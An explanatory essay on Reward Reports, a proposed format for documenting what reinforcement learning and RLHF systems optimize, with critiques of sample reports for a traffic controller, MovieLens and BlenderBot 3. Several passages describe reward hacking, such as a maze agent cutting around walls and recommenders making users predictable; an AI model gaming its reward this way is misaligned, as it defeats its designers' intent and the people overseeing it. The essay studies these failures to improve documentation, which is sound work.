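# Reward Reports: documentation of what reinforcement learning systems optimize

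## What reinforcement learning systems optimize, and what model cards leave out

A Reward Report is a versioned document in which the makers of a learning system record what the system optimizes, why they chose that objective, what feedback the system receives, how they tested it and what they changed after people began using it. The format grew out of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions and learns from a numerical reward. Its inventors intend it for a wider class of systems, including many not trained with reinforcement learning.

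Thomas Krendl Gilbert, Sarah Dean, Tom Zick and Nathan Lambert proposed Reward Reports in February 2022 in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, a white paper for the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley. They wrote it for regulators, standards agencies and civil society groups. In April 2022, with Aaron Snoswell as a fifth author, they posted a research paper, *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, which sketches the framework for people who build reinforcement learning systems. The final version appeared in August 2023 at AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society, and added as an author Soham Mehta, who had helped write one of the sample reports.

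Gilbert and colleagues base the white paper on the claim that the main worry in reinforcement learning is how designers specify the task, whereas in most machine learning it is the output, such as whether a model makes fair decisions. A company that wants its cars to learn good driving has to define good traffic flow before the learning starts, and testing the finished car will not show whether that definition was a good one.

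### From reward to behavior

Gilbert and colleagues introduce the vocabulary with an imaginary video app, where the user either watches each video to the end or swipes to the next one. The state is the system's representation of the situation, here the user's viewing history. The action is the choice of the next video. The policy is the rule for choosing an action based on the state. The reward is a number that follows each action, here the time the user spends watching.

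An engineer could hand-write a policy that always plays a recent video on the topic this user most often watches to the end. That gets boring and never finds new topics the user would like. With reinforcement learning, the engineer specifies only the policy's general form and the reward function, which assigns a number to each action in a given situation. The algorithm then plays videos, measures watch time and adjusts the policy. It must balance exploiting what already works against exploring what might work better.

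What the algorithm tries to make large is a sum over time, and usually a discounted one. If r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on, the best policy is the one with the highest expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where the discount rate γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer picks. The choice matters more than it may seem to. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of the same reward now, and one a hundred steps away for almost nothing. With γ at 0.99 the figures are about 90% and 37%. Discounting is thus one way to set the planning horizon, which is how far ahead in time or space the objective counts consequences.

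No single horizon is right for every task. Gilbert and colleagues describe a self-driving car that has to avoid obstacles. If its horizon is too short, it may learn to slam on the brakes just before each stop sign, which wears out the brakes and alarms other drivers. If its horizon is too long, it may drive slowly, below the speed limit, to save fuel or prepare for a crowded junction miles ahead. *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2022), a blog post for Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, adds that the same objective, "minimize travel time", leads to very different behavior, and different drawbacks for a city, depending on whether the task is to keep to a lane or to cross town.

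The reward function has its own way of going wrong, and the white paper's illustration is a maze. The designer wants an agent (the system that acts) to find its way through to a goal, and sets the reward at each step to

r(sₜ, aₜ) = −‖xₜ − x_d‖²

where sₜ and aₜ are the state and the action at step t, xₜ is the agent's position and x_d is the goal's. In words, the reward is minus the squared distance to the goal. A step spent ten units away costs 100 points, a step five units away costs 25, and a step at the goal costs nothing. The highest total therefore goes to a policy that gets close and does so quickly. Nothing in the formula refers to the maze. Paths through a maze wind about, and every detour costs points, so if the designer has left a quicker way open around the outside, the best-scoring policy takes it.

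This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward function in a way the designers did not want. The algorithm has solved the problem as written, and a tester who measured only the agent's final distance from the goal would record a perfect result. To catch the fault, someone has to compare the reward function with its purpose, or measure something it omits, such as how much of the route lay inside the walls. Gilbert and colleagues therefore want documentation to include measurements of behavior that the designers left out of the reward function.

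The white paper expresses doubt that experiments alone can settle the choice of reward function. Engineers run ablation studies, in which they remove one part of the reward at a time and watch how the policy changes. These studies can expose a term that the system is exploiting, but they can also leave several workable reward functions, each with a different idea of the job. In the white paper's example of an agent that washes dishes, the designer could be building a dishwasher or teaching a child to wash up. Either answer is technically fine, so somebody has to choose and should be able to give a reason.

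Designers also choose what the system can observe. A car with sensors pointed only at the road surface is easier to build than one that follows the eyes of pedestrians at the curb, but it leaves pedestrians to do more of the work of avoiding a collision, whatever its reward function.

### Three kinds of feedback, in one chatbot

The argument for a document that changes over time depends on distinguishing three loops that connect a system with the world, all of which a chatbot has.

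Within a single conversation, the chatbot picks each token (a word or a piece of one) based on all the text so far, including the tokens it has already picked. If a user asks for shorter answers, the next answer gets shorter, but the model's parameters, the numbers set by training, don't change. This is control feedback, in which a system reacts to what it observes under a fixed policy, as a thermostat does when it turns on the furnace because the room has cooled.

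The developer also collects conversations and users' ratings of them to train the next version. Many developers do this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, a second model called the reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the chatbot toward answers that the reward model scores highly. This is behavior feedback, because data from use changes the policy itself. In the CHAI post, control feedback works within an episode, meaning one run of the task, while behavior feedback works across episodes. The current policy therefore affects later ones, because it shapes the conversations that become their training data.

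Exogenous feedback occurs when the world outside the specification changes in response to the deployed system. For example, students might begin to draft essays with the chatbot, publishers might rewrite their pages so that it will quote them, and people might stop asking questions on public forums. The reward function covers none of this, yet it changes what users ask and what text the developer can later train on. Machine learning researchers already use the term "distribution shift" when the data a model meets in use stop resembling its training data. "Exogenous feedback" adds that the system itself helped cause the shift. The CHAI post gives the example of a news recommender that optimizes for clicks, which leads editors to write clickbait. The stock of articles, which the designers had treated as fixed, then gets worse.

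Designers can in principle bring an outside effect into the objective by lengthening the horizon and observing more. They can rarely do this completely, because they would first have to predict the effect. For effects that remain outside the objective, the proposal is that designers record their assumptions and later check what happened. Even a chatbot whose parameters never change after release needs this, because control feedback and exogenous feedback continue without retraining.

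### Systems that nobody trains by reinforcement learning

In 2022 the large social media platforms mostly chose content by supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples to predict something, such as whether a user will watch a video. The platform shows people the videos with the best predictions, records what they do and retrains the model on those records. Although supervised learning formally has no actions or rewards, Gilbert and colleagues call such arrangements "human-driven RL", because engineers carry out by hand the updates that a reinforcement learning algorithm would make automatically.

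A recommender that a company retrains repeatedly can be described in reinforcement learning terms. The state is the current behavior of users and video makers, and the action is the new set of model parameters the company deploys. The policy is the company's rule for retraining, and the reward is the model's accuracy on the population after people have reacted to it. In one example, a celebrity's face in the preview image at first predicts clicks very well. Once the recommender favors such images, makers of poor videos start to use them, and the face then predicts little about clicks. The company retrains the model in response, and the video makers adapt again.

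If a system is rewarded for accurately predicting users who react to its recommendations, the company can do well because its users are easy to predict, and the recommendations may be making them more predictable. This can happen without any engineer intending it. A description of the model alone would miss the problem. Gilbert and colleagues treat it as a form of reward hacking, and advise designers to consider changing the training objective to account for it and to record their reasons.

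The analogy has limits. A model that only predicts the next click cannot plan to change a user's tastes over months, and the white paper grants that simpler methods are less prone to manipulation for that reason. But these methods treat all of the world's reactions as exogenous feedback, which engineers handle with rules of thumb, such as adding some novelty or diversity to keep recommendations from growing stale. The project's website, Reward Reports, acknowledges that many questions remain about how deployed supervised systems resemble the sequential decisions of reinforcement learning. The comparison seems more useful for finding undocumented feedback loops than for predicting that a retrained recommender will behave like the agent in the maze.

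### What model cards and datasheets record

When the white paper came out, machine learning already had two well-known forms of documentation. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrowed the idea of a datasheet from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet on its operating characteristics and test results. It lists questions for a dataset's creators about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned the data, what others should and should not use it for, how they distribute it and who maintains it. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a companion document of one or two pages that covers a trained model's intended uses, measured performance and known limits. The paper emphasizes reporting performance by group, for example by age and gender together, because a model with good average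 performance can still fail badly for some people.

Gilbert and colleagues present their own form as a third, complementary one and compare the three roughly as follows.

| Document | Subject | When its makers write it | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | A trained model | Afterwards | Recommended uses, core metrics, known ethical issues |
| Datasheet | A dataset | Afterwards | Motivation, composition, collection, uses |
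| Reward Report | An optimization problem | Before and after deployment | Assumptions about the domain, planning horizon, parts of the specification |

The column on timing is a little unfair to datasheets, because Gebru and colleagues tell creators to read all the questions before collecting any data, so that the questions can still change what they do. The difference in subject is better supported. In their sample card for a smile detector, Mitchell and colleagues write that its developers tuned it "with cross-entropy loss for binary smiling classification", and they say nothing more about the training objective. That is probably enough for a smile detector, since cross-entropy is the standard penalty for wrong predictions and hardly anyone would ask why the developers used it. But if developers train a video app to maximize watch time, an outsider would want that decision explained more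 than anything else.

### Would a new model card with every update be enough?

Mitchell and colleagues recommend updating a model card with each release, and their template has an entry for how a version differs from earlier ones. They base this advice on their other sample card, which compares versions 1 and 5 of a classifier that scores online comments for toxicity. Version 1 did poorly on text with words such as "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual", but performance was more even by version 5, after work on the problem. A Reward Report's changelog is a dated list of changes and the reasons for them. A developer who updated the model card with each release and kept the old cards would have much of the same information, so it is fair to ask why another form is needed.

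"Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning" gives three replies, which are not equally strong. A system's effects can shift between updates, model cards omit why the developers chose an objective or an algorithm, and an unchanged interface can hide changes to the model.

An expanded card could easily supply the missing reasons. Mitchell and colleagues already ask developers why they chose the performance measures they report, and a question about the training objective and the alternatives they rejected would fit beside it. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) sets a precedent by adding a few security questions to the existing datasheet and leaving the rest unchanged. When Gebru and colleagues ran trials with product teams at two large technology companies, the teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions grouped in their own section, so the researchers spread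 them through the form. Teams might also avoid questions about the objective if they were added at the end.

The same web address may return answers from one model in March and another in April, which is a problem for anyone who builds on the service. Cards can deal with this if the developer issues one for every change and tells users which version they are getting. This is harder when a system learns continuously and has no distinct releases. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty with data that change very often, where they expect both the questions and the workflow to need modification. But a Reward Report depends just as much on the developer's diligence. If a company swaps models without mentioning it in a card, there is little reason to expect it to record the change in a changelog.

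Effects that change between updates are the hardest for a model card to cover, because developers write a new card when they release a new version. If the chatbot's parameters stay the same for a year while students, publishers and forums adapt to it, there is no release to prompt a new card. An expanded card would need a date for its next review and a list of outside events that require the developer to review it sooner.

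Gilbert and colleagues point out that a model card describes a component that engineers can reuse, whereas the effects they worry about belong to a particular deployment. To cover those effects, a card would also need to describe the deployment. The same language model might run a homework helper and a bank's complaints desk, and it would have one card even though the two services would affect people quite differently. A developer could write a separate card for each service, with the objective, the reasons for it, a review date and a record of what has happened since the last review. Such a card would contain most of what Gilbert and colleagues want from a Reward Report, and their argument does not depend on the name.

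## What a Reward Report asks, part by part

In the white paper, Gilbert and colleagues identify four choices that designers of a reinforcement learning system must make, and associate a risk with each. They want all four documented because someone who sees only the finished system cannot tell what else its designers might have built.

Designers have to set the planning horizon. A car that plans only as far as the next stop sign can rely on its own sensors, but one that plans around congestion miles ahead needs data about other people's journeys. This risks an inappropriate flow of information among drivers, city authorities and a car company that have never agreed to share it.

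Defining rewards brings the risk of reward hacking. Nobody has a perfect definition of good driving, so designers use something they can measure, such as not hitting things. A car with only that reward could score perfectly by never leaving the garage. If the reward comes only at the end of an accident-free trip, the car has almost nothing to learn from along the way. Designers may then add intermediate rewards, each of which the car could also exploit.

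Pruning information means limiting what the system observes and does so that it learns faster. At a four-way stop, a self-driving car might rely on its distance from other vehicles and ignore horns and hand signals. If such cars filled a city, everyone else would have to behave in ways the sensors can detect, and the manufacturer would in effect be setting traffic rules. Gilbert and colleagues call this regulatory capture, the economists' term for an agency that ends up serving the industry it oversees. They criticize Tesla for not documenting how moving its Autopilot software to cameras alone affected things like following distance.

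Designers can also train several agents together, so that each learns to anticipate the others. The risk is Goodhart's law, which the white paper takes to mean that efforts to control a metric can backfire once others learn to respond to them. If a city judged robotaxi fleets by their average speed on main roads, the fleets might learn to queue in side streets. The white paper cites as a precedent the "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading algorithms reacted to one another and briefly caused a trillion-dollar market loss.

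The choices and risks do not match one to one, since a car that cannot observe pedestrians can also hack its reward at their expense. The white paper gives only the form's headings. In the research paper, Gilbert and colleagues expand them into 26 entries in six parts, and most entries contain several questions. The entries cover the horizon, the rewards and the observations. None deals specifically with training several agents together, although according to the white paper, designers who do this should show that losses cannot spread and specify the simulations they used.

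### What the system is for

Under *system details*, the writer names the organization that runs the system and whoever is completing the report, gives a contact, and lists any research papers behind the system. The writer also gives the dates during which this reward function is in force. A user with a complaint can see whom to write to, and an auditor can check whether the report describes the current objective or one the company has since replaced.

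*Optimization intent* covers the system's purpose. The writer states the objective in words, gives the planning horizon, and explains why the system should learn from data instead of using a static model or a hand-written policy. Users can then compare the stated purpose with what happens to them. If a video company writes that its app helps people find videos they value, but the reward is minutes watched, readers can see the mismatch in the report.

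The writer also has to sort the system's measurements into performance metrics and oversight metrics. Performance metrics include everything in the reward signal, plus anything the designers use to tune the system by hand. Suppose engineers train ten versions of the video app on watch time and release the one whose users most often come back the next day. They are then also optimizing next-day return, even though it isn't in the reward function. Oversight metrics are what the designers monitor but keep out of the reward signal, such as differences in performance between demographic groups. The writer explains why each one is kept out of the reward and why it needs monitoring.

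An oversight metric is useful because the system isn't trained to improve it. If watch time rises while fewer surveyed viewers say the videos were worth their time, the company has a sign of reward hacking that watch time alone would not give. The survey becomes a less reliable check once engineers start choosing versions by its results, because it is then a target too. The form doesn't forbid that, but its definitions would require the writer to move the survey to the list of performance metrics, where a reader can see the change.

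Under "known failure modes," the writer describes earlier cases of reward hacking or misalignment in the same field and explains how the current system avoids them. This should keep engineers from repeating others' mistakes. It helps less in a new field, where there may be no known cases to describe.

### Whom the system affects

The third part, the *institutional interface*, should bring regulatory capture to light, because the writer has to state which roles of other agencies the system will take over. The writer then lists the people and bodies with an interest in the system and says what part they will have in later versions of the report. The writer also has to identify parties that the system deals with but whose interests the designers have left out of scope. A navigation company, for example, would have to state that it had not considered the people who live along its shortcuts. Another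 entry covers whether the system explains its decisions and what the explanations are for. The summary of the form also lists "computation footprint" here, but neither the paper nor the blank template has a question about it.

The recourse entry covers whether and how users or other affected people can contest what the system does. People who live along a shortcut may not use the navigation app, so a feedback button inside it would not help them. A regulator or campaign group could use an answer that acknowledges this. But the form does not require a recourse process to exist, so "none" is a complete answer.

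American environmental law is stricter. Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert (2023) report in *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* that agencies publishing an environmental impact statement must respond formally to every public comment, and that one project in 2020 drew about 59,000 comments. They also report that these statements often justified a project's effects when they should have held someone accountable for them. Reward Reports could likewise end up justifying a system's effects.

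### How the system works, and how its makers tested it

*Implementation* is the longest part and the most technical. Its likeliest readers are outside auditors and the engineers who inherit the system. It begins with how the designers built the reward function and, if the function has several terms, how they decided on the scaling. To see why scaling deserves a question, take a car with the reward

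r = −(minutes taken) − α × (number of hard stops)

where α is a weight that the designers choose. An aggressive style of driving takes 20 minutes with six hard stops, and a gentle one takes 23 minutes with one. If α is 0.5, the aggressive style scores −23 and the gentle one −23.5, so the car learns to drive aggressively. If α is 1, the scores are −26 and −24, and it learns to drive gently. The break-even point is 0.6, which means that the designers have decided, perhaps without noticing, whether avoiding a hard stop is worth more than 36 seconds. Two companies could publish the same list of metrics and put very different cars on the road.

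The other entries describe what the system observes, which changes in the world the designers have left outside the system, how they measure each part of the reward, which algorithm they use, and how they collect data and retrain. One entry covers "engineering tricks", details with a surprisingly strong effect on performance, such as the model's starting values. Because reinforcement learning is sensitive to such details, a team that rebuilt the system from the reward function alone might get different behavior without knowing why.

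The form covers rejected alternatives less thoroughly than the white paper would suggest. Gilbert and colleagues want designers to record the features and reward metrics they considered and rejected, partly so that regulators can see what other designs were possible. The form splits this subject across three parts. The writer compares learning with simpler methods in the second part, mentions other algorithms in the fourth and, "if applicable", reports in the fifth how the system behaved under other specifications. No entry is explicitly for rejected reward metrics. A video company could complete the form without mentioning that it had tried rewarding survey satisfaction and dropped the idea because watch time fell.

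In *evaluation*, the writer describes the tests done before release and their results, and can refer to a model card or datasheet for tests on fixed data. The most useful entry is on validity, where the writer states how far these tests support conclusions about the deployed system and whether it has done anything unexpected since release. A traffic controller may do well in simulation by exploiting a simplification in the simulated drivers, so this entry records how the simulation differs from real traffic. The writer also states which performance and safety standards the system has to meet and where they come from, so that outsiders can tell whether the company is judging its system by a standard it invented.

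### Cadence, triggers and changelog

The three entries under *system maintenance* are easiest to understand as one procedure. The reporting cadence entry gives the planned interval between reviews and the reason for it. Update triggers are events that require the makers to revise the report sooner, and the changelog records every revision.

Suppose the video company assumes in its first report that people finish the videos they enjoy. As an oversight metric, it surveys viewers on whether the last video was worth their time. It plans a review every six months, or sooner if fewer than 70% say yes. In the third month the figure drops to 62%, so the team investigates and finds that video makers have begun to hold back the ending until the last second. The assumption was reasonable at the time, but exogenous feedback has made it false. The team changes the reward function, corrects the affected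 answers in the report, and adds a dated entry with the change, the survey result that prompted it and the assumption that failed.

Gilbert and colleagues call the changelog "the key difference" between Reward Reports and other machine learning documentation. It ties each change to the earlier reports, unlike the version notes on a model card, so readers can follow what the makers used to believe and what changed their minds. In their sample report on Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, Gilbert and colleagues advise designers to reconsider their metrics at every entry, including whether each still belongs under performance or oversight. They also want designers to record how the system is expected to behave after a planned change, so that the next review can test the prediction.

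The procedure depends on who sets the thresholds, and the form lets the company set them. If the video company had set its trigger at 40% instead of 70%, it would have noticed nothing until the scheduled review. One of the suggested triggers would take away some of the company's power by letting a defined group of stakeholders demand an audit.

Mehta and colleagues, who include the lead author of the form, concede that a Reward Report also "falls short" of tracking performance on key metrics over time. A changelog includes only what somebody noticed. They propose collecting users' feedback continuously, sorting it by the measures of a standard benchmark and using the results in each new version of the report. They suggest HELM, which tests language models on the same scenarios and scores them on seven measures, including accuracy, bias and toxicity. The proposal would make versions easier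 to compare, but it would help less with exogenous feedback, because people who never use the system send no feedback about it and a standard scenario does not change as the world does.

### When the reward is itself a learned model

An engineer can print a hand-written reward function on one line and explain each term. In RLHF the reward comes from the reward model, usually a language model that the developer has adapted to output a score. For each pair of answers that a rater has compared, training adjusts this model to reduce

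L = log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen))

where r_chosen and r_rejected are its scores for the answer the rater preferred and for the other one. With equal scores the loss is about 0.69. It falls to about 0.13 if the preferred answer leads by two points, and rises to about 2.13 if it trails by two. Nothing in the formula describes a good answer. That comes from the raters, their instructions, the examples they saw and the language model underneath, so documentation of the objective has to cover all of these.

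A Reward Report covers this only briefly. Under algorithmic details, the writer gives the form of any intermediate model, such as a reward function, and other entries cover bias in measurement and sampling. In 2023, when RLHF was the main method of fine-tuning chatbots, two papers co-written by Gilbert discussed the matter in more detail.

Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, drew up questions for the makers of reward models under three headings. (Their version of the formula has the two scores the other way round, evidently a slip, since it would teach the model to favor rejected answers.)

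- **Model.** How does the choice of the underlying language model affect the reward model, and which of its biases carry over? How do the original model, the reward model and the finished chatbot differ?
- **Data.** Who are the raters, and how many does it take to represent a population? Do they follow their instructions or their own values, and does labeling for hours shift their preferences? Is a choice between two answers a good way to express a preference? Do the developers treat disagreement as noise or as information?
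- **Optimization.** Does training really maximize the reward model's score, and should it? Does the chatbot change in the way the raters' written instructions intended? Should a preference about health advice count the same as one about food?

Lambert and colleagues consider Reward Reports suitable for answering the question about intentions, because developers can refine their goals from one version to the next. The form has no entry for most of their other questions. It also lacks a test of the reward model itself, which they consider overdue. They suggest comparing the model's scores for harmful and neutral texts, and searching for strings of text that score unexpectedly high or low. Outsiders can attack a closed chatbot through its public interface, but they can't do this with a private reward model, which the company may reuse to train its next chatbot. Some developers were already training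 directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. Lambert and colleagues thought their questions would still apply, but that auditors would need other methods to answer them.

In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) explain how a learned reward can be wrong even when raters answer honestly. For example, a rater might always give type A answers a value of 1, but give type B answers a 10 in 40% of cases and a 0 in the other 60%, when the rater overlooks their merit. Type B averages 4, yet A wins 60% of the comparisons, so the reward model learns to prefer A. Raters also disagree with one another. In three well-known projects, agreement among raters or between raters and researchers ranged from 63% to 77%. The usual methods treat this disagreement as noise, so the majority's preference wins.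 Testing may not reveal these problems, because developers mostly judge a reward model by whether people approve of the chatbot it helps produce, and they also trained the reward model on human approval.

Casper and colleagues list eleven items that companies should disclose, to the public or at least to auditors, when they use RLHF for high-stakes or safety-critical applications. The Reward Report form covers some of them.

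| Item on the 2023 list | Closest entry in the Reward Report form |
|---|---|
| Pretraining process and data | Partial: data collection and sampling bias |
| Selection and training of raters | None |
| Choice of examples for rating | Partial: sampling bias |
| Type of feedback | Partial: how the makers measure the reward |
| Quality control and agreement among raters | Partial: consistency of measurement |
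| Loss function and treatment of disagreement | Partial: form of the reward model, nothing on disagreement |
| Tests of the reward model, with red teaming (deliberate attempts to make it fail) | None |
| Tests of the policy, with red teaming and checks for risky capabilities such as deception | Partial: tests in general |
| Internal and external audits | Partial: an audit demand as a possible trigger |
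| Expected risks and failure modes | Partial: failures already known in the field |
| Plans to monitor and correct failures | Yes: system maintenance |

Casper and colleagues cite Reward Reports as a leading proposal for regular reporting, but their list also has gaps. It has no item on why the developer chose this objective over another, on recourse for the people affected, or on the reasons for each later change. A company documenting a chatbot's objective in 2023 would have needed questions from both Reward Reports and the list.

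## Four sample reports and what they reveal about the form

Gilbert and colleagues filled in the form for four systems and published the results with their paper. Three of the systems are real (a film recommender, a chatbot and a game-playing program), and the fourth is an imaginary traffic controller. The people who ran the real systems did not write these reports as part of their work, so the samples are better evidence about the form's questions than about how a company would answer them.

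### A traffic controller and its log

Project Flow is a research tool for training self-driving cars in simulated traffic. Gilbert and colleagues imagine that Caltrans, California's transportation department, runs a Flow-trained controller at a freeway exit near the Oakland-Berkeley border. Self-driving cars subscribe to the controller as they approach, and it recommends lanes and accelerations. By driving smoothly, these cars are supposed to prevent stop-and-go waves among the human drivers around them.

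At each step of the simulation the controller earns

r = 25 − |25 − v| − 0.1 × Σ max(1 − hᵢ, 0)

where v is the overall speed of traffic in meters per second, 25 is the desired speed (about 55 mph), and hᵢ is the headway of subscribed car i, meaning its distance in seconds from the vehicle ahead. There is no separate term for collisions. A crash ends the simulation, and the controller then earns nothing more.

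Suppose traffic is moving at 20 m/s and one car follows the car ahead by 0.6 seconds. The low speed lowers the reward by 5 points and the short headway lowers it by 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.04, which leaves 19.96. Twenty-five cars would have to follow that closely to lower the reward as much as slowing all the traffic by 1 m/s. The controller may still learn to keep its distance, because tailgating sets off the waves that slow everyone down. But the plain-language summary lists following distance next to speed and collisions and doesn't show how little weight it has. The report has only one sentence on how the designers chose the weights, which states that stakeholders agreed on them.

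The changelog has six entries.

| Version | Date | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | October 8, 2020 | First draft, based on simulation only |
| 0.2 | January 1, 2021 | Trial on the real road begins, with a review and retraining every six weeks |
| 0.3 | February 14, 2021 | Planning horizon grows from 500 m to 800 m of freeway |
| 0.4 | April 1, 2021 | Officials report that the controller throttles diesel vehicles, and add oversight metrics for them |
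| 0.5 | May 15, 2021 | Officials note a "significant decline" in diesel traffic at the exit, and change nothing |
| 0.6 | June 12, 2021 | Residents complain, and an emergency meeting sets up a task force |

Version 0.3 shows how useful the form can be. The controller received less reward on the real road than in simulation, so the engineers held a review. Either the simulated human drivers were unrealistic or the simulated road was too short for traffic waves to develop. The simulated drivers matched traffic data from 2019, so the engineers lengthened the simulated road to 800 meters. Anyone who later questions that length can look up the previous one and the reason for the change.

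The controller made it harder for diesel vehicles to get through the exit, though Gilbert and colleagues don't explain why. Their drivers started using residential streets near Emeryville, a neighboring city, and residents complained, mostly about noise. This is exogenous feedback, because the reward doesn't depend on where vehicles go when they avoid the exit. In version 0.6, the controller was still meeting its targets on the key performance metrics.

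At the emergency meeting, Caltrans staff were able to trace the trucks in Emeryville to the throttling at the exit by going back through earlier log entries. Without those entries, they would have had noise complaints from one city and a traffic program in two others, with no obvious link.

But the problem had been in the log since April 1, ten weeks and two versions earlier. In April the officials saw no rise in accidents or drivers' complaints, so they added metrics and left the controller alone. By May the new metrics showed the decline. According to the report's maintenance section, an update prompted by a significant shift in an oversight metric should give the size of the shift and the officials' best explanation for it, and if possible suggest other designs. The May entry has none of these. Caltrans could decide whether such a shift called for a new report at all, so the rule was easy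 to pass over. Even in June nobody changed the controller. The task force got two more regular meetings, or about twelve weeks, to make a recommendation.

Emeryville also had no formal say in the system. Only Caltrans, Oakland and Berkeley attended the regular reviews, and the recourse entry lets only the two cities' departments contest the system's performance. Emeryville's residents had to complain to the public works departments of cities they didn't live in. The stakeholders entry does warn about heavy vehicles that accelerate unlike the simulated ones, but Gilbert and colleagues print only version 0.6, so a reader cannot tell whether the warning was written before the complaints. Readers need the old versions as well as the changelog to check when an entry was written.

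The report also has some bookkeeping errors. One entry dates the first record of the throttling to version 0.3, but the log puts it in 0.4. The log for 0.3 lists an update to a section on computation footprint that the report doesn't contain. An hour of simulation is given as 1,800 steps of 0.2 seconds, which add up to only six minutes. These are small slips in an invented example, but the form's own inventors made them, and a busy transport department would probably make more. The log is only useful for tracing causes if its dates are right.

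### The change that MovieLens's log leaves out

MovieLens is a film recommendation site that researchers at the University of Minnesota have run since 1997. Its sample report gives it about 250,000 users and 30,000 films. A supervised model predicts how each user would rate each film, and the site lists the films in order. Until late 2014 the order depended on the predicted rating alone. Since then, according to the report, the site has ranked films by

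0.9 · rank(predicted rating) + 0.1 · rank(popularity)

where popularity is the number of ratings a film received in the past ten days, and "rank" rescales each quantity so that the top film gets 1 and the bottom film gets 0.

On predicted rating alone, an obscure film with a rating rank of 0.95 and a popularity rank of 0.20 would place above a current hit with 0.90 on both. With the popularity term, the obscure film scores 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.875 and the hit scores 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.90, so the hit comes first. A film overtakes one with a higher predicted rating whenever its lead in popularity rank is more than nine times its deficit in rating rank.

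This is a change in what the system optimizes, which a Reward Report is supposed to track. The entry on performance metrics dates it to version 4.0. The changelog entry for that version, from November 2014, lists the new interface, clickable stars, a choice of recommender models, the removal of a legend, a new sign-up process and a new source of film posters, but doesn't mention popularity. It also omits a change in how the researchers tested their models. They had tested mainly for accuracy and now tested for diversity and popularity as well.

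A reader who relied on the changelog would conclude that the objective stayed the same for 17 years. Gilbert and colleagues wrote the log afterwards, from a published history of the project, which may explain why it reads like a list of releases. The template doesn't help, because it calls for "updates and lessons learned" without singling out the reward function. Requiring each entry to answer "Did the objective change?" would have been enough to prompt the writer to record such changes.

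The reasons for the change are also thin. The report attributes the blend to evidence that it improves user satisfaction, but gives no figures and doesn't explain why the weight is 0.1. It explains the sign-up process much better. New users used to have to rate 15 films before getting any recommendations, which took 6.8 minutes on average, and 12.6% gave up. A later designer could use that kind of reason, but it appears under "engineering tricks" rather than in the log.

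The popularity term may also have created a feedback loop. Gilbert and colleagues note that people can only rate films they have seen, and are more likely to rate the ones that appear on a page. Showing a film to more people may therefore bring it more ratings, which would raise its popularity and move it further up the list. With a weight of 0.1, the effect could be small. But the report attributes changes in users and their tastes mostly to outside causes, while acknowledging that the data are too coarse to detect the site's own influence. Its statement that no one has observed reward hacking is therefore weaker than it sounds. The completed form describes every part of this loop, but in separate entries, and no question requires the writer to connect them.

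### Documenting somebody else's system

Meta released the chatbot BlenderBot 3 in August 2022 and invited the public to rate its messages. Gilbert and colleagues wrote its report from public documents and correspondence with its makers, but much of the information they needed was missing. Meta had not disclosed how often it would retrain the model or what would prompt retraining. They left the entries on measurement and engineering tricks blank. Under the system's environment, which is meant to cover drift and outside effects, they wrote "Online environment, personal computers" and added that, as far as they knew, the chatbot could not be built into other services.

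Most seriously, the report doesn't settle what BlenderBot 3 optimizes. One entry lists three possible goals, with the caveat that Meta might prioritize or reinterpret any of them. Another lists users' votes and several safety classifiers as performance metrics, and a third describes the reward as minimizing safety risk. The report treats the share of unsafe messages as an oversight metric, although the safety classifiers that measure it are already listed as performance metrics. Some of this confusion comes from the system itself, which Meta did not present as a reinforcement learning product, and an outsider cannot resolve it by reading more carefully.

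The entry on evaluation is the best part. Users reacted positively to only 4% of messages from the largest model and flagged about 1% as off topic. Gilbert and colleagues suspected that people reacted only to exceptional messages, so the chatbot might be much worse than its feedback suggested. The figures come from *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which counted reactions to 9,197 messages. The sample report relabels the 1.1% of messages that users called "nonsensical or incorrect" as "nonsensical/inappropriate", although users marked only 0.16% as rude or inappropriate.

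Meta's later data support the suspicion. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analyzed 2.8 million of the chatbot's messages from August to November 2022 and paid crowdworkers to judge a sample. The crowdworkers rated 16.9% of the sampled messages bad, whereas users had given a thumbs-down to about 2.2%. For inappropriate messages the figures were 1.1% and 0.1%. If the sample was representative, users left some 460,000 bad messages unflagged and flagged about 56,000 messages in all. The flags were also unreliable. Of the messages that users had marked as nonsensical, the crowdworkers considered 53% good, which suggests that users didn't flag only the worst messages.

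The sample's log ends in January 2023 with the statement that BlenderBot 3 had received no updates, followed by a long paragraph on a different Meta model. That June, Xu and colleagues published a retrained version, BlenderBot 3x. In experiments on a smaller model, training directly on users' votes had brought no significant gain, so they used a reward model trained on crowdworkers' judgments, users' votes and safety data. When the reward model missed some poor answers, they added rules to catch repeated phrases and bad punctuation. Crowdworkers rated 94.4% of the new model's answers good, up from 85.3%. These changes to the objective, with their reasons and results, would have made an excellent changelog entry, but Meta published them in its own format.

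Xu and colleagues also report something closer to exogenous feedback. In a small trial before the launch, few users tried to provoke the chatbot. After the launch and the press coverage, many wanted to talk about divisive politics, or about Meta and its chief executive. About 30% of users held conversations that the researchers classed as adversarial. An insider could have recorded this in the sample report's blank and one-line entries.

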